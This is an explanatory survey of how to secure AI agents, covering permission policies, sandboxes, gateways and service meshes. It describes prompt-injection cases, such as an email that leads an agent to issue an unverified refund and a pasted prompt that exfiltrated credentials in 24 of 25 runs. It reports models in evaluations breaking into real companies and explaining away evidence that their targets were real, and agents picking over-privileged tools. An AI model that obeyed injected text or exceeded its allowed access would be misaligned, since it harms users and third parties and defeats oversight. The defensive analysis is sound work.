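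Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Hand-written rules stopped these too, because their author knew which tools to trust. Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task requires. Shi and colleagues therefore removed two AgentDojo attacks that steered the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. The skill that refunds every open complaint poses a similar problem, since a policy for clearing complaints would probably allow refunds.

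### MiniScope and the smallest permission

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that calculates the permissions a task needs from the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish, so nobody has to write rules. The system first records which operations each scope authorises. If every operation under one scope is also available under another, it places the first scope below the second in a hierarchy. Scope names alone can be misleading. Outlook's `Mail.Read`, for example, is not a subset of `Mail.ReadWrite`, although the names suggest it is.

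The agent then submits a plan listing the operations it intends to use. Taking the narrowest scope for each operation might seem sufficient, but 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations can be reached through more than one branch of the hierarchy, and one scope may cover several operations more economically than a separate scope for each. MiniScope therefore solves an optimisation problem:

minimise Σ cost(s) · x(s)

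Here x(s) is 1 if the solution includes scope s and 0 if it doesn't. Every planned operation must be authorised by at least one included scope. The penalty for including a scope is the number of operations it authorises. MiniScope prompts the user to grant any missing scopes once, for the session or permanently. It stores the user's real credentials without sharing them and checks each later call against the granted scopes.

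Suppose a user asks for a reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope has to request a broader scope, which gives the user a chance to notice. The unverified refund wouldn't trigger such a request. MiniScope doesn't check argument values, so once the user has granted the refund scope, it allows a refund to any account. Zhu and colleagues chose this coarse level because people who must approve every recipient and file may start approving without reading.

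Calculating the permissions worked better than asking a model to choose them. Given the same scopes and plans, three proprietary models from 2025 chose the smallest permissions 70% to 83% of the time, and two open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also found six real connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, offered only tools for reading messages, but requested scopes that also let it change and delete them. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to running time. On simulated Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Models generated all the test requests, so real users might see a different rate.

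A calculation also needs there to be a single smallest set of permissions, and Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, found that often there isn't one. Two sets may each be enough for a task, with no permission that could be removed, while each allows something the other doesn't. This happened for about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and 3% on Google's. Xu generated the tasks from the companies' own permission tables, so these are not rates for real workloads. For example, an agent can read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with either a BigQuery scope that allows 286 operations, of which 144 change something, or a read-only cloud scope that allows 565, of which 61 do. The first is smaller if you count operations, as MiniScope does, but an operator worried about damage to data would prefer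 the second. Xu recommends showing both to whoever approves the grant.

### Who should write the policy

Mellafe Zuvic would not allow any part of a ScopeGate policy to come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even if the operator prepares it in advance. If a model could add accounts to the verified set, an injection that corrupted the refund request could also corrupt the set, and the check would compare one false value with another.

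Operator-written rules are limited by what operators think to include. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a policy language with a formally verified checker, acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy. Shi and colleagues add that fixed rules suit an agent's changing tasks badly, because a policy loose enough to let the agent email Alice an update will not protect an inbox when the agent is only asked to summarise it.

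Model-written rules can adapt to the task, provided that the model starts from a trustworthy request. In *ToolFence* (2026), the model that writes the policy reads only the authenticated request and the tool definitions, never anything the agent retrieves. It can still restrict arguments whose values the agent will discover later, by requiring them to come from a named field in a named tool's result. Progent's first policy also depends on the user's request being benign. But Zhu and colleagues point out that users paste web pages and messages into their requests, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated request may lead to a policy that is too broad.

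The shop has a harder version of this problem. Its trusted instruction is something like "answer customers and refund faulty goods", which doesn't specify an order, amount or account. Those details arrive in emails from strangers. A model could write a narrow rule for the kettle only after reading such an email, and under Progent that rule would be an expansion that needs approval. Staff would have to review every refund if they approved each expansion themselves, but if software approved them all, a stranger could get their own account number approved by sending a persuasive email. For this agent, the shop has to write the rule itself, and the rule has to use the shop's records to match each order to an account.

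Some systems limit the model's role in authorising a call. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a model answers set questions about the call, such as whether the user's request justifies the recipient, and fixed rules turn the answers into a decision. *ActGov* (2026) limits the model to extracting particular facts, including where an argument came from. An injected instruction can no longer succeed just by getting a model to output "allow", but it can still cause a wrong answer, especially in *MetaPermit*, whose model reads earlier tool results when judging the call.

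Attack tests alone cannot show which approach leaves an agent with the least unnecessary authority, because they cover only the actions that the attacks attempt. *Ajar* (2026) measures this authority directly by presenting a defence with calls that a task doesn't need and measuring how many it allows, weighted by the harm they could do. Across five defences on AgentDojo, the result changed with the model making the decisions, and even between runs on identical input, so an operator cannot know in advance how tight a model's policy will be. Tightness also did not determine how many legitimate tasks the agents completed. Two defences with almost the same score on unneeded calls differed by 37 percentage points in task completion.

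The disagreement is mainly about granting permissions. A model that can only remove them can at worst block useful work, so even a manipulated one cannot give an attacker new powers. Progent lets an operator set fixed rules that apply first, and a model-written policy cannot permit what they forbid. The shop could write the few rules that protect money and let a model narrow the remaining permissions for each task. Mellafe Zuvic's complete ban is stricter than defending against prompt injection requires, since a model could draft rules before reading anything from a stranger and a person could check them. The ban makes more sense against a model with a hidden backdoor from training, which Mellafe Zuvic also considers.

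### Agents that choose more power than they need

Even a good policy usually leaves the agent a choice of permitted tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) studied that choice with a benchmark of 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it alone. Three were ordinary, and three had wider access, made longer-lasting changes or bypassed a safeguard. To change an employee's manager, for instance, an agent could use the personnel system or write directly to the database.

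The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, and a second call would succeed. The agent had five turns. Yang and colleagues counted an over-privileged choice whenever the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of eleven models made such choices in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

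The errors made the agents use powerful tools much more often. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but switched to a powerful tool in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. The published rates therefore describe agents facing deliberately introduced errors. In a later run without the errors, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks, compared with 70.4% with them.

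That later run comes from Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, who repeated the benchmark on eight models in October. Most rates were similar to the published ones, but Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 12.9% instead of 55.9%, so the figure for any single model may depend heavily on the set-up. They also tested two remedies. One was an instruction to use the least powerful sufficient tool and to retry at the same level after a failure. The other was a label on each tool stating its privilege on a scale from 1 to 10. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, were:

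| Added to the prompt | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool at any point | Task completed without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The first column of results uses the June study's measure, which makes the labels look more effective than they were. With labels alone, the model often tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, even though a second attempt with an ordinary tool would have worked. The instruction did more to prevent this. Yang and colleagues had also found that an instruction helped, but less so as failures accumulated.

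Claude Sonnet 4.6 was cautious, using a powerful tool in only 7.9% of tasks, but it completed just 19.9% of tasks overall. It usually failed because it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. In many workplaces that would be the right response to an outage, though it counts as a failure on the benchmark.

Ordinary safety training didn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to refuse harmful requests. Its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at the choice of tool worked better. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of retrying with ordinary tools, then rewarded them for finishing tasks that way. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its scores on general knowledge and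 mathematics.

Newer models may do better when nothing fails. Xu offered six frontier models a choice of sufficient permissions and asked for the one granting the least additional authority. In 99% of 1,708 decisions, they chose one that granted no more than the task needed. Yet in 22% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one.

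Neither training nor prompting reliably eliminates an agent's use of a powerful tool when an ordinary one will do, so leaving the powerful tool off the list in those cases is more reliable. For the shop's agent, the shell is such a tool. If the refund server were down for maintenance, the agent might use the shell to finish the job, even with no attacker involved.

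## Sandboxes and virtual machines around the agent

A coding agent is of little use without a shell, but tool lists and argument checks do not restrict a shell very well. A command such as "run the tests" can start a script that starts dozens of other programs, and a check that reads only the command cannot detect what those programs do. Operators can instead run the command in a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach, whatever the program tries to do.

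Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes the sandboxes in three products: claude.ai, a chat service that can also run code on Anthropic's servers; Claude Code, which works on a developer's own computer; and Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. Developers rarely publish this much detail. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger who had often complained that thin documentation makes it hard to know how far to trust a sandbox, called the account fantastic.

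### How a sandbox restricts a command

Programs must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files or send data, and the kernel can block these requests. An operating-system sandbox attaches limits to a program when the program starts, and every program it launches inherits them. Claude Code uses existing tools for this, Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. This resembles Anderson's reference monitor because the kernel checks each request no matter how the model worded the command, but a modern kernel is far too large to test completely.

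Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the manual for this feature, lists the default limits. A sandboxed command can change files only in the folder where the developer is working, but it can read nearly everything else on the computer. Its only route to the internet is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic:

1. The command asks the proxy to connect to a domain.
2. The proxy looks for the domain on a list of approved ones and forwards the traffic if it finds it there.
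3. If the domain is new, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow it. An administrator can have Claude Code refuse new domains instead.

A command inside the sandbox cannot switch off the proxy, because the proxy runs outside it. But the proxy reads only the domain name, not the encrypted contents, so it would not stop a leak to an approved domain.

The safest place for a password or key is outside the sandbox, where the agent's commands cannot read it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* gives the example of Claude Code on the web, which runs on Anthropic's servers and works on code stored on GitHub. Inside the sandbox, the agent has a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's own proxy. When the agent submits a change, the proxy checks the credential and confirms that the change is going to the permitted branch (a separate line of development within the project). It then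 attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. An attacker who took over the sandbox might still submit bad code to that branch, but could not steal the token and use it elsewhere.

The shop can use the same approach to stop shell commands from issuing refunds. It can either remove the payment key from everything the shell can read or leave the payment system off the list of approved domains. The refund server runs outside the sandbox and keeps the key.

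### Why file and network limits need each other

According to Anthropic's manual, a sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access. A command that can read secret keys and contact any server can send the keys to that server. Blocking network access alone may not be enough, because a command that can change any file may be able to alter the parts of the system that enforce the block.

An internal test at Anthropic in February 2026 showed how much can depend on these limits. A researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included routine setup steps, along with an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, the agent sent the credentials 24 times.

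All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result shows that this prompt worked reliably, not how often such tricks succeed in general. Defences in the model were of little help because they judge an action partly by whether the user wanted it, and here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same script. It concludes that only the environment could have stopped the leak, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

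Under Claude Code's default settings, commands can read most of the computer, so most of that protection comes from the network limit. If a command tries to reach a new domain, Claude Code asks the user, who has just pasted in the attacker's instructions and may well click "allow". A company worried about this attack would do better to have Claude Code refuse new domains automatically and block commands from reading the folders that hold credentials.

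### Approval fatigue

Claude Code launched without a sandbox. The agent could read files freely, but it needed the user's permission to change a file, use the network or run most commands. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers, who could understand the commands they were approving. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts pay less attention to each. Its usage data showed that users approved about 93% of prompts.

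Users approved 93% of the prompts, so most prompts interrupted them for something they were willing to allow. This doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of a coding agent's requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve those too. The share of harmful requests that users let through would be a direct measure of fatigue, but Anthropic does not report it.

Anthropic also found that experienced users auto-approved actions about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often. Supervising this way may suit an attentive expert, but it becomes harder as agents write longer commands, and harder still when one person has to watch several agents.

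The sandbox lets Claude Code run commands within set limits without asking for permission. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut permission prompts by 84%, which suggests that most of the earlier prompts were for actions that fixed limits could cover. The figure measures convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped, and Anthropic's employees may not be typical users.

A model can handle some of the remaining requests for the user. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. Because of that miss rate, Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

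### Operating-system sandboxes, gVisor and virtual machines

Anthropic's three products isolate the agent in different ways, mainly in which kernel handles its requests. Commands in Claude Code use the computer's own kernel. So do programs in an ordinary container, which gives them a separate set of files and processes. claude.ai runs code in a container with an extra layer called gVisor, a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles as many of the container's requests as it can. Cowork uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor separates this guest from the real computer, the host.

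| | Operating-system sandbox | gVisor container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's example | Claude Code | claude.ai | Claude Cowork |
| Start-up cost | Very low | Starting a container | Booting a whole system |
| Files within reach | The developer's project, and most other files for reading | Temporary files on a server | Folders the user has shared |
| What remains if an attacker controls the kernel handling the agent's requests | Nothing on that computer | The limits of the host server | The hypervisor |

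The last row is the main reason to use a virtual machine despite its drawbacks. Cowork's original design had six main isolation mechanisms. Anthropic expected two of them to keep working even if the agent gained complete control of the guest, because they operated outside the guest's kernel. It deliberately kept the other four minimal. The security firm Pluto Security examined Cowork's disk image and log files and found little protection inside the guest, which had no firewall rules and ran one background program with full administrator rights. Pluto Security concluded that the virtual machine's boundary provided nearly all the protection, which fits Anthropic's description.

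Pluto Security also found that the virtual machine had four processor cores, 4 GB of memory and a 10 GB disk image, which is a noticeable burden on a laptop. Containers are much lighter. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that a container used about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at peak, so 512 of them used only 5% of a large server's memory.

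Start-up time matters most when each command gets a fresh environment. A Firecracker microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine, starts in under 200 milliseconds, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Sandlock* (2026) notes that an agent may only need to run a piece of Python that takes 50 milliseconds, and it presents a sandbox intended to start in under 10. If one environment lasts for a whole session, a delay of 200 milliseconds hardly matters. *Sandlock* also notes that gVisor can slow down or break some software build tools.

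Loading the packages and data that a program needs can take longer than starting the environment. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this delay by preparing a set of small snapshots, each with the packages that one group of programs is likely to use. It started 3 to 22 times faster than existing methods using the same storage, and finished whole runs 1.3 to 3.3 times faster. Improvements like these are making speed a weaker reason to choose a sandbox that shares the host's kernel.

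Running an agent in a virtual machine also hides its activity from security software, as Anthropic discovered when companies evaluated Cowork. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors each computer for suspicious activity. This software could detect that a virtual machine was running but not what was happening inside, because the boundary that confined the agent also kept the software out. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

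OpenAI (2026) describes monitoring its own use of its coding agent, Codex, with both endpoint software and Codex's logs. The endpoint software raises an alert about unusual activity, and the logs show what the user asked for, which tools ran, and who or what approved them. Codex's local commands run as ordinary processes on the employee's computer, where endpoint software can observe them. A company that depends on such software may therefore reasonably prefer a weaker boundary that it can monitor over a virtual machine, at least until it can collect live records from inside the virtual machine.

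### What stays outside the sandbox

Claude Code has both permission rules and a sandbox. It checks the permission rules before running any tool, including the shell, the file editor, the web fetcher and MCP tools. The sandbox applies only to shell commands and the programs they start.

Suppose a developer wants to keep the agent out of a folder of customer records. The sandbox setting `denyRead` prevents shell commands from reading the folder, but the agent can still open it with the built-in Read tool. A permission rule that denies `Read` for the folder blocks both routes, because Claude Code also adds the folder to the sandbox's limits. The sandbox's list of approved domains also doesn't restrict the web fetcher. According to Anthropic, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments) have the user's full access. To put everything behind one boundary,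 the developer has to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

The shop's refund server is also outside the shell's sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't prevent the unverified refund. It also doesn't stop the harmful skill from calling the refund tool, though it would confine any scripts that came with the skill and ran from the shell. It helps more with the over-privileged subtask, because the shop could give the second agent's shell a separate sandbox with a copy of the complaints and no network access. The shop would still have to withhold the refund tool by other means.

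Two of Claude Code's defaults weaken the sandbox further. If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without it, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. Administrators can change both settings, and should do so if their company relies on the sandbox.

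Codex similarly separates its sandbox from its approval policy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that, by default, commands on a developer's computer can write only in the project folder and have no network access, and that Codex asks before running a command that needs more. Codex also makes some folders in the project read-only, including the one that holds its own settings. This guards against the kind of failure seen in Amp, where an injected instruction led the coding agent to expand its own list of permitted commands.

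In the cloud version of Codex, setup scripts can use the network and secret keys to install what the project needs. Codex removes the keys before the agent starts, and by default the agent works offline. The drawback is that the agent can't do a task that requires a key, such as testing a live connection to a payment service.

OpenAI requires its employees to keep Codex in the sandbox, through settings they cannot override. It lets some common commands, such as those for viewing proposed code changes, run outside it without approval. A second model reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox and can approve low-risk ones. If that review hits an error or times out, the action does not run.

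Cowork began with a stricter design. The whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox determines whether each command must run inside, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can cause the wrong result. But when Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't respond to the user. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer, such as databases.

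Anthropic judged that moving the loop had little effect on security because the virtual machine still restricts the code the agent runs. This holds for shell commands, but according to Anthropic's current overview of Cowork, the agent now reads and writes files and fetches web content directly on the user's computer, under permission checks in the application. A mistake in one of these checks could expose other files on the computer, whereas in the original design the agent would still have been confined to the virtual machine. Cowork now resembles Claude Code, with a strong boundary around commands and ordinary software checks on everything else.

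### Boundaries left open by mistake

In Anthropic's experience, well-tested components such as hypervisors and gVisor held up, and the failures came from the newer code around them. For example, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a malicious project could run commands before the user agreed. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings. Anthropic's own network proxy also failed by letting data leave through an approved domain.

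Even well-built components give no protection if someone misconfigures them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments. Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

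Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into more of its systems.
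- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

The connection was open, so the models did not have to break out of anything. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told that everything was simulated, and Anthropic thought they had mostly believed it.

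Anthropic revised this explanation in September. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It had also widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It now attributed the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. They tended to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and they were willing to risk harm to finish it.

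Anthropic gathered part of the evidence by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with altered information. When it made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

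The revision makes a working boundary more important. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, whatever was wrong with the models. Instructions saying that the models had no internet access did not restrict them, and may have helped them explain away signs that the systems were real. In a later test, some of Anthropic's monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the reasoning that the environment was simulated. A block on outgoing traffic avoids this weakness because it does not depend on the model's reasoning.

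These tests are a poor guide to how often agents would do such things in ordinary use, because the models were asked to carry out attacks and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well those rates predict behaviour outside a simulation.

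Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to have the model look for weaknesses in it under close supervision. It also asks them to keep keys outside the sandbox and monitor each run as it happens. It wants instructions to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the first still applies if the sandbox is misconfigured. In its own recent evaluations, Anthropic found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had used, but none of these cases had compromised an outside system.

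### Usefulness and supervision

Tight boundaries can prevent useful work. Code running in claude.ai can do little damage, but it also can't reach the files on a user's computer. Docker, a common program for running containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Some evaluations need the internet, so they can't run in a sealed environment. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases on real websites, including some in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data.

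Anthropic and OpenAI reply that a boundary makes an agent more useful because people no longer need to approve every step. OpenAI's *Sandbox* argues that users can let Codex work independently if they rely on enforced limits and not only on the agent's intentions. The fall in permission prompts at Anthropic supports this, as does the choice of a fixed boundary for Cowork, whose users often can't judge a shell command and so gain little from being asked to approve one.

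The reply is most convincing when everything the task needs is inside the boundary and people can undo any damage there. A software project under version control meets both conditions, since developers can inspect the agent's changes and restore earlier versions. A folder of office documents may not meet them, which is one reason Cowork lets users share a folder in a mode that allows changes but not deletions.

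The case for supervising a sandboxed agent less closely is much less convincing when its useful actions take effect outside the sandbox. The shop could give its agent's shell no network access and only a folder of complaints, and lose very little, because the agent answers customers and pays refunds through other tools. Staff could then let the agent run any script to count and sort complaints. But they would have no reason to watch refunds less closely, because the sandbox doesn't restrict them.

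## Gateways and service meshes in the network

The shop's refund tool runs outside the agent's sandbox, but calls to it travel over a network. An operator can put a proxy on that path to refuse certain calls. The proxy runs separately from the agent, so an email that deceives the agent doesn't change the proxy's rules. Companies have used such proxies for years to control traffic between ordinary programs, and several projects are now adapting them to agents.

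### How a service mesh works

A large application often consists of many small services that call each other over a network. An online shop might have separate services for orders, stock and payments. Each service has to encrypt its traffic and check who is calling, and if every team writes its own code for this, some will make mistakes. A service mesh moves this work into a layer of proxies that one team can manage for the whole company.

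In the original design, every service has its own proxy, called a sidecar. When the order service calls the payment service, the request passes through the order service's sidecar and then the payment service's. The services' code doesn't change. A central program called the control plane sends the sidecars their rules.

Istio is an open-source mesh that usually runs on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. According to Istio's *Security Model*, the control plane often also serves as a certificate authority, issuing certificates that prove each service's identity. Microsoft's Istio guide, *Security*, explains that this identity comes from the Kubernetes account the service runs under, and that the control plane replaces the certificates automatically.

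The sidecars use these certificates for mutual TLS, in which the caller and the server both prove their identity. In ordinary TLS, the encryption that protects websites, only the server does. Istio's *Security Best Practices* warns that anyone with a valid certificate can still access a service unless the operator adds authorisation rules. Istio's proxies also accept unencrypted traffic by default, so that a company can introduce the mesh gradually.

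Authorisation rules work at two levels. A connection-level rule might let the shop's agent connect to the order service and the refund server but not to the stock service. A request-level rule checks details of an HTTP request, such as its path and method, so it could let the agent read an order but not change it. Istio recommends denying everything by default and then listing what to allow.

Request-level rules can fail when the proxy and the service interpret a request differently. In Istio's example, a rule blocks the path `/data/secret`. A request for `/data//secret` doesn't match the rule, so the proxy forwards it, and the service ignores the extra slash and returns the secret. To prevent this, Istio can standardise paths before checking them. Rules that list permitted paths are also safer than rules that list forbidden ones, because the proxy then rejects any path that doesn't match.

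### A tool call in the mesh

Rules about paths are of little use for MCP because a server usually receives calls to all its tools at one web address, with the details in the body of each request. *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway* (Jausovec, 2026) points out that a gateway that reads only paths and headers cannot distinguish the tools. MCP's new routing headers let gateways identify the tool by name when both sides use the July version of the protocol, but the arguments normally stay in the body. InfoQ (2025) reported that Istio and similar meshes could not directly recognize MCP sessions, so companies had to write custom extensions and still learned little about agents' prompts or which tools they called. Linkerd, another open-source mesh, was adding MCP support at the time.

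In a mesh whose sidecars can read MCP, the refund for the broken kettle would take this path:

1. The harness sends the tool call to the refund server's address. Network settings in the agent's pod redirect it to the agent's sidecar.
2. The agent's sidecar opens a mutual TLS connection to the refund server's sidecar and presents the agent's certificate.
3. The refund server's sidecar verifies the certificate and checks whether this agent may connect. It then reads the tool's name and checks whether the agent may call `issue_refund`.
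4. If both checks succeed, the sidecar forwards the call to the refund server, which runs the tool and sends the result back along the same path. Otherwise the sidecar refuses the call, and the refund server never receives it.

The certificate identifies the account an agent runs under, so the mesh can restrict the over-privileged subtask only if it runs under its own account. If the shop runs its complaint-sorting agent as a separate service with its own account, the mesh can refuse that agent's refund calls. If the complaint-sorting agent instead runs inside the process of the agent that started it, both use the same certificate and the mesh treats them as one caller.

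Istio's support for agents is at an early stage. In March, CNCF (2026), the foundation that oversees Istio and Kubernetes, announced experimental support for agentgateway, an open-source proxy that reads MCP messages. According to Istio's *Use agentgateway*, the feature is off by default, and the settings listed as supported are for routing traffic, with no rules for individual tools. The Kubernetes project Kube Agentic Networking is designing a standard way to write access rules for individual tools. It has built part of this in a prototype but warns against using its newer, dynamic rules in production.

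### Mesh, central gateway and egress filter

A company can also use agentgateway on its own as a central gateway. Its agents connect to the gateway instead of to each MCP server, and the gateway forwards the calls it permits. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the project, says this gives the company one place to control authentication, authorisation and routing for many tools and models.

Jausovec explains that agentgateway applies its rules twice. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway removes those the agent may not use, which keeps them out of the model's context. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway checks the rules again, so an agent that guesses the name of a hidden tool still cannot use it. The gateway can also hold the credentials for each server and attach them only to calls to that server.

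With no rules, agentgateway allows every call. If an operator writes only rules that forbid particular tools, the gateway allows all the others, including any that the server's developer adds later. Once the operator adds a rule that permits something, the gateway refuses any call that no rule permits.

agentgateway's *MCP authorization* notes that these rules can refer to the tool, the server and the caller's identity but not to the call's arguments. They could let the shop's agent use `issue_refund` but could not check the account. For that, the shop would have to attach a separate program, which Jausovec describes, that receives the arguments and can reject or change the call. If this program compared the account with the one on file for the order, it could stop the unverified refund. The shop must also choose what happens if the program is unavailable. The safer setting refuses the call,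 and the other lets it through unchecked.

An egress filter is simpler and needs no knowledge of MCP. In July 2026, CNCF published an example that uses NGINX, a common web proxy, to confine the open-source agent OpenClaw. Firewall rules on the machine drop any outgoing traffic that doesn't go through NGINX. The sample configuration permits only two domains, nginx.org and duckduckgo.com, and records every request for later review. According to the article, restricting where an agent can communicate doesn't make its decisions correct or safe.

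| | Service mesh | Central gateway | Egress filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source example | Istio | agentgateway | NGINX |
| Traffic it handles | Calls between services in the mesh | MCP calls that agents send to the gateway | All connections leaving the agent's environment |
| Typical rule | This agent may connect to the refund server | This agent may call `issue_refund` | The agent may contact this domain |
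| Likely way around it | The agent's code avoids its own sidecar | A shell command contacts the service directly | Data leaves through a permitted domain |

### The proposal to make the network the main checkpoint

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, go further than any of these products. They think companies should mainly use the network to control what agents do and disclose. Their design draws on older network research. In Ethane, a system from 2007, a central controller decided which machines could communicate, and simple switches enforced its decisions. Its designers stressed that such policies work only if all traffic passes through the enforcement point. Other researchers proposed networks that carried no traffic until the sender had permission. Tran and colleagues would similarly start each agent with no outside access, then,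 for each task, grant it limited permissions that specify the destination, the type of data and the purpose.

Tran and colleagues accept that fixed rules are not enough, because a rule that stops an agent from contacting an unapproved service will not stop it from sending too much information to an approved one. To judge what an agent may share, they use contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, under which a transfer of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. These norms cover the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms of the transfer. For example, it may be proper to share medical details with a health app but not with a restaurant-booking service. They want to turn such norms into a check that runs each time data passes between parties, using the sender, the recipient, the task and labels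 on the data.

Their design gives each agent a sidecar and puts the control plane where agents cannot reach it. Suppose injected text leads the shop's agent to upload customers' addresses to the approved file-sharing service:

1. The sidecar intercepts the upload before it leaves.
2. A classifier considers the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and the risk. It then sends the request either to fixed rules or to a context-aware check.
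3. Fixed rules would permit the upload if they only required an approved destination. The context-aware check would also consider the user's intent, the current task and the agent's recent actions, and might conclude that collecting suppliers' reports doesn't require sending out addresses.
4. The sidecar allows the upload, blocks it, removes the addresses or asks a person, and it records the decision.

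The outcome can therefore depend on the classifier, and Tran and colleagues list accurate risk classification as an open problem. They also acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate the context the agent supplies so that the check approves something it should refuse, and that the system cannot control what an outside service does with data once it leaves the company. They add that fixed rules suit agents known in advance, but agents often start sub-agents and find new tools while running.

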